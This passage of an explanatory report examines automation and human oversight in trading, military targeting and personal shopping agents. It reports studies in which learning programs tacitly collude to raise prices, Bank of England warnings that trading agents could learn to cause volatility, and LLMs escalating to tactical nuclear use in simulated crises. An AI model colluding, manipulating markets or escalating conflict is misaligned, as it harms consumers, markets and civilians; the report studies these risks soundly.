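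In its order against Knight, the SEC also acknowledges that automation speeds up trading and lowers some costs. Going back to human approval of each trade would probably lose much of this benefit, and would also bring back slower reactions and typing errors.

This defence covers only some gains in speed. Replacing a clerk who takes several seconds to update a price helps investors, because the posted price is more accurate and the firm posting it takes less risk. Cutting the response time from 10 millionths of a second to 5 mostly changes which firm wins the race. Aquilina and colleagues estimated that ending these races would cut the cost of trading by 17% on top of the earlier savings.

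### Circuit breakers

Exchanges have tried to slow trading without requiring anyone to approve individual trades. The oldest method is the circuit breaker, which stops trading after a large price move. American exchanges introduced market-wide ones after the crash of October 1987. Share trading now stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7%, and again if it falls 13%. A 20% fall ends trading for the day. Individual shares have had their own automatic pauses since the Flash Crash.

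Many people fear that traders who expect a halt will rush to sell before it begins, and so trigger it. Economists call this the magnet effect. China seemed to provide an example in January 2016, when it introduced a 15-minute pause after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. On both 4 and 7 January, prices reached the first threshold, trading resumed after the pause, and prices reached the second within minutes. On 7 January the market was open for less than half an hour in total. Regulators suspended the scheme after four trading days.

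The two thresholds were close together, and anyone who had not sold before the second was reached could no longer do so, which gave people an unusually strong reason to sell quickly. The American experience was better in March 2020, when market-wide breakers stopped trading on four days at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. A working group led by the exchanges concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. However, the exchanges were judging their own rules, and central banks intervened heavily in the same weeks.

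Circuit breakers on individual shares can also interfere with one another. On 24 August 2015, American exchanges halted trading in 471 shares and funds a total of 1,278 times. Traders price a fund by looking at the shares it holds, so they struggled to price funds while some of those shares were halted. A pause gives traders more time to think, but it can also remove information they would have used.

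### Speed bumps and batch auctions

A speed bump delays messages by a tiny, fixed amount. The American exchange IEX sends incoming orders through 38 miles of coiled cable, which delays them by 350 millionths of a second. The fastest firm still arrives first if everyone waits equally long, but IEX can use the delay to reprice certain resting orders automatically before a faster trader can trade at the outdated price. Hu (2018), a study by an economist then at the SEC, found that spreads across the market narrowed when IEX became a full exchange.

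The effects of a speed bump depend heavily on its details. In 2015 the Canadian exchange Alpha began delaying orders that would trade at once, while some firms that posted prices could pay to avoid the delay. Chen, Foley and colleagues found in *The Value of a Millisecond* (2017) that these firms used the extra time to withdraw their prices when they saw a large order arriving elsewhere, at the expense of the traders on the other side. Traders on Alpha's rival exchanges ended up worse off.

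In a batch auction, which Budish and colleagues prefer, the exchange collects orders for, say, a tenth of a second and then trades them all at a single price, instead of processing them one at a time. This weakens the race in two ways. A firm that is a ten-thousandth of a second faster than its rival benefits only if the news arrives in the last ten-thousandth of a second of the interval, which happens one time in 1,000. And if several firms want to trade against the same outdated price, the one that offers the best price wins, so competition gives most of the gain to the person on the other side of the trade.

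The theory behind batch auctions is persuasive, but there is little evidence from large markets. Taiwan's stock exchange held auctions every few seconds until March 2020, when it switched to continuous trading. Cboe runs very short auctions in Europe, but they handle only a small share of trading. An exchange that adopts batches when others don't may lose customers who want to trade immediately, and many exchanges earn money by selling fast connections. Batches would also do little in a crash like the one in 2010. If too few people want to buy, an auction will set a low price more fairly but won't bring in more buyers.

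### October 2025: sales that nobody could pause

Cryptocurrency markets run all day and night, and nobody has the power to pause them all. On 10 October 2025 Donald Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff on Chinese goods, and prices fell sharply. The data firm CoinGlass counted about $19 billion in forced closures of trading positions in 24 hours, the largest total it had recorded. The closures affected 1.6 million traders.

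The mechanism depends on borrowing. A trader with $1,000 might take a position worth $10,000, so a 10% fall would wipe out the deposit. The exchange's software closes the position before that point, without asking the trader, so that the exchange doesn't take a loss. Closing it usually means selling, which pushes the price down and triggers more closures. On some exchanges the sales didn't raise enough money, so the software also closed other traders' profitable positions, a last resort called auto-deleveraging.

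Faulty information made matters worse on Binance, the largest exchange. A token called USDe, which is supposed to stay near $1, fell to about 65 cents there while trading much closer to $1 elsewhere. Binance's software valued traders' deposits using its own prices, so it closed some positions that had enough backing at prices across the wider market. Binance later paid about $283 million in compensation. Comparing prices on several exchanges before closing positions might have prevented many of these sales. Petrov made a similar check when he compared the satellite alarm with radar.

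A longer pause would have been harder to justify. If prices keep falling while an exchange waits, its customers may end up owing more than their deposits, and someone else has to cover the loss. A pause on one exchange would also have sent sellers to the others. Part of the fall reflected real news about trade, so some of it would have happened at any speed.

### Programs that learn to collude

Fast programs can cause harm without crashing a market. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, had simple learning programs set prices for competing products in a simulation. Each program tried different prices, recorded the resulting profit, and gradually favoured what had worked. Nobody told the programs to cooperate, and they could not communicate, but they learned to keep prices well above the competitive level. When the researchers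 made one program cut its price, the other cut its own for a while before both gradually raised their prices again, so undercutting was unprofitable.

*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) reports a similar result for simulated traders that had private information and learned by trial and error how aggressively to trade on it. In some markets, they learned to hold back and to punish any trader that didn't. In others, they held back because they shared a flaw in how they learned. After a few unlucky results, they underestimated the profit from aggressive trading and then tried it too rarely to correct the estimate. In both cases, their profits rose and prices became less informative.

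These simulations had few competitors and long training, so they don't show that such collusion is common in real markets. They do show a problem that approving each trade would not solve. Each trade would look reasonable to a reviewer, because the harm lies in a pattern across several firms. A regulator with records from all of them might detect the pattern, but could struggle to prove an agreement because the firms never made one.

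### AI agents that trade

The programs in the Flash Crash followed fairly narrow rules, but an agent built on a language model can read the news, form a plan and change its strategy. In July 2026 NDTV Profit's *JPMorgan Builds AI Agents That Beat 60/40 Model in Backtests* reported on eight agents that divided money between shares and bonds. All eight beat a standard portfolio after allowing for risk when tested on the past two decades, and the best earned 0.7 percentage points a year more. Language models may have learned from their training data what happened in those decades, which would make the test much easier than investing in an unknown future. JPMorgan's strategists were wary of handing these decisions to an agent.

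Financial firms already use agents widely, but seldom give them much freedom. In a survey that the Bank of England and the FCA published in October 2026, 80% of the firms that answered in full used agents to support human decisions. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) adds that 46% had agents that could act within set restrictions and 2% had agents with broad autonomy. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) notes that only 105 firms gave full answers, so the figures describe those firms and not the whole industry. The traders St. Clair interviewed for *Agentic traders 'a long way off', say their human counterparts* (2026) expected to keep their jobs for some time, partly because of the risk of rogue agents, though they had an obvious interest in that conclusion.

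Regulators worry most about agents that behave alike. In *Agents of change* (2026), Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, warned that agents responding similarly to the same trigger could amplify market swings. The Bank is working with the Bank for International Settlements and Germany's central bank to simulate markets and find out which design features lead agents to herd. In an earlier report, described in Gizmodo's *Autonomous AI Could Wreak Havoc on Stock Market, Bank of England Warns*, the Bank said agents might learn that volatility is profitable and act to cause it. According to Jakubowski's *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (2026), Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, also warned in November 2026 of collusion and the withdrawal of buyers and sellers.

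These are mostly warnings about what could happen. Agents could also steady a market if they reasoned differently from one another, or recognised a panic and bought. Lisa Cook, a US Federal Reserve governor, said in November 2025 that generative AI in trading could both increase and decrease stability. But testing each agent alone would not reveal how a group behaves. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) says recent incidents have shown how hard it is to control both individual agents and groups of them.

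Agents may also remove delays that banks depend on but never planned. Many customers leave money in a low-interest account because moving it is a nuisance, and in a panic some take hours or days to act. An agent could move the money as soon as it detected a better rate or a worrying headline. Michael Barr, another Federal Reserve governor, warned in November 2026 that even legitimate agents could speed up bank runs, as CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* reports. Each agent might be serving its owner well, since the first customers to leave a failing bank are most likely to get all their money out quickly.

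Breeden thinks it is probably unrealistic to have a person in the loop for every action an agent takes. The Bank is exploring whether markets need something like a circuit breaker or kill switch that would limit or stop trading market-wide if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. A sudden stop could create new risks, because firms often buy one asset while selling another to reduce their risk and could be left with only one of the two trades completed. Stopping only the faulty agents would require knowing which orders came from them, and Business Quarter reports that financial firms still need ways to establish which system started a transaction, for whom, and with what authority.

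## Military operations and human judgement at speed

Exchanges cancelled the worst trades after the Flash Crash, but nobody can undo a missile strike or has the authority to pause two hostile armies at once. Armed forces automate anyway, partly because they fear losing to a faster enemy, and they do it in three quite different ways.

Some defensive systems fire automatically at incoming missiles and aircraft, within limits people set beforehand. Decision-support software proposes targets to people, who decide whether to attack. Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without a person approving each one. An air defence system in automatic mode also meets the usual definition of an autonomous weapon, but it has the much narrower job of guarding one place against whatever flies towards it. Most public argument is about autonomous weapons, though the best-documented deaths involve air defences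 and decision support.

### The Patriot shootdowns

The Patriot is an American missile system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and shoots them down. Its crew can approve each launch or use an automatic mode, in which the system fires unless someone stops it. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen.

On 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when the software of a US Patriot missile battery classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Tornado didn't answer the signal that asks aircraft to identify themselves, probably because its equipment had failed. According to the British Ministry of Defence's 2004 inquiry, the battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They fired, killing both men aboard the Tornado. The inquiry found that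 the crew's training had focused on recognising threats rather than false alarms.

On 2 April a Patriot destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Paul Scharre, who helped write the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, describes the case in *Army of None* (2018). The software had misidentified the jet as a ballistic missile. Crews were keeping their launchers on standby after the earlier accident. An officer ordered them to make the launchers ready but did not intend for them to fire. The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready.

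The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot crews used a largely automatic procedure and had learned to trust the software. That made sense for a heavy missile attack, but the batteries engaged only nine ballistic missiles, while friendly aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Even a classifier that mistook only one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile would raise about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would be wrong.

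The panel also judged that Patriot had definitely stopped eight of the nine missiles and probably the ninth, so taking away its speed would have seriously weakened the defence against missiles. The panel wanted crews to have a better picture of the surrounding air traffic and a larger part in running the battery. The limits on automatic fire in 2003 suited a different war, and a commander could also restrict it to periods when a large missile attack is likely.

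### USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. The ship's sensor data was correct, but the crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter. The captain gave the order to fire, and all 290 people on board died.

The ship carried Aegis, then the Navy's most advanced system for tracking aircraft. The system's recordings showed a plane climbing steadily along a commercial route and transmitting a civilian code, but crew members told the captain that it was descending towards the ship and had sent a military code. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the Navy's investigation, found that the captain had three minutes and 40 seconds between hearing of a possible threat and deciding to shoot. He thought that stress had led the crew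 to fit what they saw to the attack they expected.

The shooting down of Flight 655 is good evidence against assuming that a person will correct the machine, but weaker evidence for letting the machine decide. The airliner was heading towards a warship in combat and had not answered radio warnings, most of which went out on a military frequency it couldn't receive. A program with simple rules about unidentified aircraft might have fired too. The design of the ship's displays also contributed to the mistake. The large screens didn't show altitude, so crew members had to read changing numbers from a small display. Fogarty recommended adding altitude to the large screens.

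### Lavender

Decision-support systems do not, in principle, require anyone to decide within a minute. In April 2024, the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine reported on Lavender, the system behind the 20-second reviews that Hill and Gerras cite. According to the Israeli intelligence officers it interviewed, the software rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to be militants, and at its peak had marked about 37,000 as suspects. *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks* (Keating, 2026) repeats the report's finding that officers often served as a "rubber stamp", although the system was wrong up to 10% of the time.

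At 20 seconds a name, a person can check 180 names in an hour, about 18 of them wrong if the error rate is 10%. The content of the check was probably a bigger problem than its length. Officers told +972 that they mainly confirmed that the target was a man. This would catch a woman whom the software had listed by mistake, but not a male police officer or a man with the same name as a militant, even if the officer spent an hour on it.

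The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for comparing intelligence sources and said analysts examined each target independently. The 20-second figure comes from one officer's account, so it doesn't show how long reviews usually took. The National's *AI at war in Iran* (2026) quotes a researcher who thought it almost certain that Israel was using Lavender or something similar against Iran, but this was an inference.

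### Maven and the school at Minab

The United States struck more than 1,000 targets in Iran on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, with the help of the Maven Smart System. Maven, made by the American company Palantir, combines satellite images, surveillance and other intelligence for planners and commanders. The Washington Post reported that Maven was generating and prioritising targets, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*.

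Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said in an interview replayed in Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* that planning about 1,000 targets for the 2003 Iraq war had taken 50 to 100 people six months. In Iran, he said, one person did the equivalent work for twice as many targets in two weeks. If this is true, the labour for each target fell from at least a week of one person's time to about two and a half minutes. Sankar was promoting his company's product, and the comparison doesn't show which checks those minutes included.

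One of the targets was the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the city of Minab. Most counts of the dead exceed 150, including more than 100 children. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, and an American database still listed it as a military site.

By 2017 walls separated the school from the base, and a 2018 satellite image showed a football pitch and play markings. In 2019, years before the strike, an intelligence analyst recorded the changes, but in a tool not connected to the official targeting database. Other staff reviewed the building several more times without updating that database, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026). The database dates from the 1980s and often depends on manual entries, and its replacement is years behind schedule.

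Intelligence staff, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders then each had a chance to question the target. Five reviewers who each independently catch half of all errors would let only one error in 32 through, but the later reviewers add almost nothing if all five trust the same record. Officials told Bloomberg that confidence in the military classification stayed high at every stage.

Bloomberg's investigation, summarised in NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*, also found that the Pentagon had cut the staff who work to prevent civilian harm by about 90%. Their team at Central Command, which ran the attack, had shrunk from ten people to one. No civilian-harm specialist looked at the Minab site, because the rules didn't require it. Some personnel also expected Maven to flag outdated information. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying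 data or for finding faults in it, and that there was no evidence its software was to blame. The reviewers may therefore have relied on a check that the software wasn't making.

It remains unclear how much AI contributed. Maven's AI may have recommended the school, moved it up the list, or merely passed on an existing entry. The Pentagon's investigation had been nearly complete for months by October, but officials planned to hold the report until at least after the November elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The public account therefore depends heavily on anonymous officials. Outdated records can also lead to deadly strikes without AI. In 1999 American bombers hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, partly because military databases still listed the embassy at its old address.

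AI probably made the campaign's tempo possible. Diplomatic talks collapsed shortly before the war, and staff had only days to assess more than 1,000 possible targets. Laurie Blank, a former Pentagon lawyer, told Bloomberg that a rush to hit planned targets is different from a rushed response to an attack. The United States chose when to start, so it could have waited or begun with fewer targets.

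Software might also have prevented the mistake. The school had its own website. The Los Angeles Times reports that some experts want automatic checks against public sources such as Google Maps, which would flag conflicts for a person to examine. Palantir has since changed Maven to look for facts that would disqualify a target, and The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* reports that Central Command has tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence.

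Nobody knows whether such changes save lives. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) studied early American use of the system in Somalia and found that civilian harm had increased, with no evidence that the AI had reduced it. Other changes in the campaign could explain the increase. Nobody can calculate how often Maven's users are wrong without records of whether targets were identified correctly. Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told a congressional commission that the Pentagon should check this for AI-assisted systems after each operation.

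### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, an AI-assisted intelligence report nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship. CNN first reported the incident in September, and Ynetnews gives a detailed account.

An analyst at US Special Operations Command entered intelligence about the cargo of a ship in the Middle East into a chatbot. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report, then circulated it. Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were already in the air when officials looked at the report more closely and discovered the mistake, which one source told CNN "almost started a war".

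People who distrust human oversight can cite what happened before the aircraft took off. The software could not send a report or launch a plane, but a person accepted its answer and others prepared an operation based on it. The second use of AI made a chatbot's guess look like checked intelligence, so readers had less reason to doubt it.

People who want to keep a human making the decision can point to the late check. The officials had time to look again because the ship was slow. If an automated system had launched the boarding as soon as the report arrived, nobody could have made that check.

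CNN did not report why they looked again. If they did so only because somebody had a bad feeling, and not because a rule required it, the safeguard might not work next time. One source said that this was not an isolated error, and the press is less likely to learn of mistakes that nobody catches. American officials told CNN that there was no single set of rules for verifying AI-generated information before an operation. Labelling AI-generated reports and requiring a second source before an armed boarding would take little time compared with moving the aircraft and troops.

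### What jamming does to control in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine has given armies a reason other than speed to automate. Pilots steer most small attack drones there by radio while watching live video. Jamming often breaks that connection just before impact, and then even a quick pilot cannot control the drone.

One solution is software that steers the drone for the last stretch of its flight. The pilot marks a target on the video, and the drone continues towards it even if the signal fails. In a 2025 report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, Kateryna Bondar estimated that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. On those figures, a unit that needed five to ten drones for one hit would need fewer than two. This gives armies a strong incentive to automate that has little to do with faster decisions.

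This kind of autonomy is limited, because a person still chooses the target. After the signal fails, though, the pilot can't call off the attack if a civilian car pulls alongside or the soldiers in the vehicle surrender. Radio jamming makes autonomy attractive, but both armies also use drones that trail a thin optical cable, which jamming can't affect. The pilot of a cable drone stays in control until impact, but the cable adds weight, limits range and can snag.

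A shortage of pilots adds to the pressure to have one person supervise several drones, which leaves less time for each decision. If one person supervises ten drones and each finds a possible target every five minutes, they have an average of 30 seconds for each decision. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told the congressional commission that AI in Ukraine had compressed decisions from hours to minutes. According to Military Times, she doubted that a person supervising several such systems could recognise a bad recommendation and intervene in time.

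Reports conflict on whether anyone already lets weapons choose their own targets. In The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons*, Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, pointed to media reports of early use of fully autonomous systems in Ukraine. Experts cited in IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules* said there was no evidence yet that anyone was using fully autonomous lethal weapons. Wreckage seldom shows whether a person was controlling a drone, since the same model may fly with or without a pilot.

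The commission opened its hearing with an example of what a machine might miss. In Kirkuk in 2004, an American squad leader named Nick Ellison came across two young men firing a machine gun from a car. He was close enough to make eye contact with one of them, saw panic, and told his soldiers not to shoot. The men were celebrating their brother's wedding. A drone that attacked anyone firing a machine gun would have killed them, but a pilot watching a blurred picture from ten miles away, unable to see their faces, might have done the same.

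### Flash wars

Each of these cases involves one side's mistake, but Scharre also worries about what happens when both sides automate. In a "flash war", a term he modelled on the Flash Crash, one country's systems respond to another's so quickly that a small incident becomes a battle before any leader knows about it. Rival armies have no equivalent of the exchange that can halt trading for everyone. They also keep their software secret, so neither side can test how their systems will behave together.

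A fast exchange of attacks doesn't necessarily escalate. Suppose each side answers an attack with 20% more force than it received. After ten replies, the fighting is about six times as intense as it was at the start. If each side answers with 20% less, the intensity falls to about a tenth. The pace doesn't change either result, but it determines how long people have to step in. Ten replies take ten seconds if each takes a second, and ten hours if leaders discuss each one for an hour. Two fast systems with strict limits on retaliation could therefore be safer than two slow governments that always hit back harder. A pause matters most when people have set those limits badly or can't know the other side's limits.

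No flash war has ever happened, as far as anyone knows, so researchers have relied on wargames. In *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), Yuna Huh Wong, John Yurchak and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, describe one about a crisis in East Asia in which both sides had autonomous forces. Players could choose how much independence to give their machines, and some increased it to show resolve, as a government might move troops to a border. The machines' speed led to escalation that the players had not intended.

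The use of autonomy as a signal is the more surprising result. It suggests that leaders may take people out of the loop when a crisis is most dangerous, because doing so makes a threat more believable. But this was a single game with no real autonomous weapons. The people running it had to decide how such weapons would react, so the result depended partly on what they already believed.

Kenneth Payne, a professor at King's College London, tested the judgement of AI models in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and then chose a public signal and an action, which didn't have to match. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To imitate accidents, the simulation sometimes made an action more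 severe than the model had chosen, and the opponent saw only the result.

In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield. The models rarely went on to all-out nuclear war, but none ever surrendered or made a deliberate concession. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in games with no fixed end, but became much more aggressive in games with a known deadline.

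The results are alarming, but they don't show that a machine would be worse than a president. Payne had no human players to compare with the models, and people in wargames also use nuclear weapons more readily than real leaders have. The models had only the information provided in the simulation, and newer ones have since replaced all three. The experiment also provides little evidence about speed, because the models could reason at length before each move. It provides more evidence about the quality of their advice, which matters even where a person makes the final decision.

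In November 2024 President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement is not a treaty and has no means of verification. It also doesn't cover the warnings and recommendations that reach the person who decides. If AI prepared everything a leader read, the leader might have no independent evidence to check it against, such as the radar reports Petrov had.

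### What American policy requires

American policy on autonomous weapons doesn't require a person to approve each attack. Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't define an appropriate level, so setting limits before launch could satisfy it. According to Gallego (2026), a letter from a US senator to the defence secretary, the policy also requires weapons to work as intended, operate within a limited area, and allow people to end an attack.

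Senior officials must review an autonomous weapon before development and again before deployment, unless it is exempt. One exemption covers supervised systems that defend bases and ships against sudden attacks. The 2023 revision made the review requirements clearer but added no major new restrictions. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association told Breaking Defense that he thought the revision was meant to encourage commanders and project managers to go ahead.

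The 2023 wording may change. On 5 June 2026 President Donald Trump signed a memorandum ordering the armed forces to adopt AI faster and reversing several of Biden's oversight requirements (DefenseScoop, 2026). The Pentagon was given 90 days, until early September, to update the directive, and officials must then review it every year (Small Wars Journal, 2026). Gallego was concerned that a rapid update would shorten testing or reduce commanders' ability to exercise judgement.

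Other American documents point towards more autonomy. The targeting doctrine of April 2026 describes future systems in which AI starts an action while a person monitors it, and says that future wars may require "completely autonomous systems". It also warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas. NDTV's version of Bloomberg's report on the doctrine included a Pentagon statement that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. That statement about the present can be true alongside the doctrine's description of a possible future. By December the Pentagon was setting deadlines for a new Autonomous Warfare Command, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

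Suppliers have also tried to set limits. Early in 2026 Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that barred the Pentagon from using its models in fully autonomous weapons or for mass domestic surveillance. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* calls the Pentagon's response unprecedented coercive action against the company.

### The Geneva talks

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. Countries have discussed them in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. The convention's 128 member states work by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

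On the first day of the latest conference, held from 16 to 21 November 2026, Russia blocked the agenda by demanding that observers speak only at the end. No other state supported it. After talks that ran through the last night, the members agreed to spend two years working out an "instrument" on autonomous weapons. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that they settled on the word "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate". A group of government experts will recommend whether the result should be legally binding.

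Supporters of a binding treaty include Brazil, Ireland and several African states. In October, 163 states had backed a resolution at the United Nations calling for negotiations on an instrument, according to Anews. Supporters give several reasons:

- The user of an autonomous weapon may not know which target it will hit, or when and where. That makes it hard to obey existing laws, which require attackers to distinguish civilians from fighters and to avoid disproportionate harm to civilians.
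- Autonomous weapons could leave a responsibility gap of the kind that Matthias and Sparrow described.
- Armed groups and criminals could get hold of the weapons.
- Many people think it is wrong for a machine to decide to kill someone, however accurately it chooses. UN Secretary-General António Guterres calls this a "moral red line".

Most campaigners want to ban only some autonomous weapons. Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition, would prohibit those that target people or that nobody can meaningfully control, and would regulate the rest. An automatic defence against missiles could therefore remain legal.

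The United States, Russia and Israel oppose binding rules. They argue mainly that the laws of war already apply to every weapon, so a commander who uses an autonomous one to attack civilians is breaking existing law. American diplomats proposed five years of work on non-binding guidelines instead. India and Turkey have also supported the American position, according to Military Times' *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (2026). Britain, Germany and France wanted talks that left the legal status open, and the final agreement is close to that position.

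Opponents of a treaty are right that the law already applies to autonomous weapons. But the existing rules don't specify how much a commander must know about a weapon's behaviour before switching it on, or how long it may then operate alone. The Red Cross thinks the rules don't deal adequately with the risks these weapons pose. A treaty could limit the area and duration of a weapon's operation and the kinds of target it may attack. Officers could follow such limits and courts could apply them. Compliance would be harder to verify than with a ban on mines, because a change in software or orders can turn a supervised weapon into an unsupervised one.

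A treaty of this kind would probably not cover the strike at Minab or the report on the Chinese ship, because people made the decisions in both cases. Rules for decision support would have to cover different things, such as how old the data may be, how independent each check must be, and how many targets a staff may approve in a day.

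## Personal choices made by software agents

The case for keeping a person involved in most personal choices rests on the worry that people who let software agents choose for them lose some control over their own lives, perhaps without noticing. It can't rest on preventing disasters, because few of these choices could cause one. If an agent orders the wrong coffee, for example, the buyer can usually return it.

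### Why hand over a choice at all?

Many personal choices are tedious, and people have limited attention to give them. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a December 2025 experiment in which the company gave 69 employees $100 each and an AI agent to trade their belongings with one another. Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals without consulting the employees again. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, from more than 500 listed items. The median price was about $12, and hardly anyone would read 500 listings and negotiate for an item at that price. Afterwards, 46% of participants said they would pay for such a service.

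An agent may also avoid the human tendency to give too much weight to whichever difference between two products stands out. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026) models an assistant that shows a shopper the two best products and an agent that buys the best one. The agent removes the distortion, but how much the shopper gains depends on how firms then change their prices.

Giving up a choice can be an autonomous act. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin used the example of Odysseus, who ordered his sailors to tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Odysseus had fewer options once he was tied up, but he was doing what he had decided to do. Similarly, someone who hates shopping can act autonomously by letting a software agent buy their clothes so that they can spend Saturdays with their children.

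### Two senses of autonomy

Harry Frankfurt pointed out in a 1971 essay that people have desires about their desires. A smoker can want a cigarette and also want not to want one. In Frankfurt's view, people act of their own free will when they are moved by a desire they want to be moved by. Dworkin similarly described autonomy as the capacity to reflect on one's preferences and accept or try to change them. A software agent respects autonomy in this sense if it acts on values its owner would endorse on reflection.

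Autonomy can also mean having real options under one's own control. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz imagined a man stuck in a pit with enough food to live on. The man can choose only when to eat and whether to scratch his ear, so he has little control over his life even though he makes decisions all day.

A person can have either kind of autonomy without the other. Frankfurt described an addict who endorses the desire for the drug but could not resist it anyway. A reluctant smoker in a well-stocked shop has plenty of options but still acts on a desire they would like to be rid of.

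Suppose an agent has reordered the same coffee for four years. The price may have risen from £8 to £11 a bag, which adds £72 a year at two bags a month, and the customer may now prefer tea. The arrangement still seems to pass both tests, because the customer chose the coffee and can cancel at any time, but nothing has prompted them to think about it. As with Maes's learning agents, the agent could also treat a habit as a firm preference. Asking the customer once a year, or whenever the price rises by 10%, whether to continue would fix most of these problems.

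An agent that rents a flat can do more harm, because a lease may last a year. It might follow its instructions and find two bedrooms for under £1,200, half an hour from work. But people often discover what they want by looking. Someone might walk into a smaller flat and realise they would give up the second bedroom for a balcony. The agent could reasonably search and book viewings, and leave the person to visit a few flats and sign the lease. Even then, the person can't choose a flat the agent left out. In Elon University's *Credited Responses* (2023), the futurist Jamais Cascio expected this to be the most common situation by 2035, with people fully in control of which option they take but not of which options they see. He thought the loss could be minor if people could easily choose something they weren't offered.

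The message of condolence is a harder case. Suppose an agent learns that the father of its user's colleague has died, then writes and sends a kind message for the user. The user might agree with every word and could have written their own message, but much of what it means to the colleague depends on the user having stopped to think about them, and the agent can't do that for the user. If the user values being a friend who takes trouble, the message doesn't express that value, so it fails the first test after all. If the agent only suggests a few lines because the user doesn't know what to say, and the user rewrites and sends them, the agent leaves the important part, thinking about the colleague, to the user.

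### What sways a shopping agent

In the coffee and flat cases, the agent at least tries to get what its owner wants. Experiments suggest that shopping agents also respond to things their owners would probably consider irrelevant.

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock online shop that displayed eight products in two rows of four. They generated 500 versions of the page for each of eight kinds of product, randomly varying the positions, prices, ratings and badges, and had three AI models choose. They then estimated a score *U* for each product, such that

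chance of choosing a product = e^*U* / (the sum of e^*U* over all eight products)

A badge that adds *b* to the score multiplies the odds of a sale by e^*b*. For Claude Sonnet 4, an "Overall Pick" badge added 1.06, which multiplied the odds by 2.9 and raised a 10% chance of being chosen to 24%. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the same badge raised a 10% chance to 43%. Claude Sonnet 4's score fell by 1.62 for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of the price, so a seller that gained the badge could multiply its price by e^(1.06/1.62), or about 1.9, and keep the same chance of a sale to that model.

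A product's position also affected the models' choices. Claude Sonnet 4 chose a product about five times as often when it was in the middle of the top row as when it was in the bottom right corner. Telling the models to ignore position made little difference, and the bias remained when they received a plain list instead of a page. When the saving was small, GPT-4.1 failed to choose the cheapest of several otherwise identical products about 9% of the time.

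People also favour products at the top of a page, and Allouah and colleagues did not test any people for comparison. But an update can change a model's bias for all its users at once. When Google updated Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model's bias moved from the bottom row to the top. A seller could lose customers after an update like that without having changed anything.

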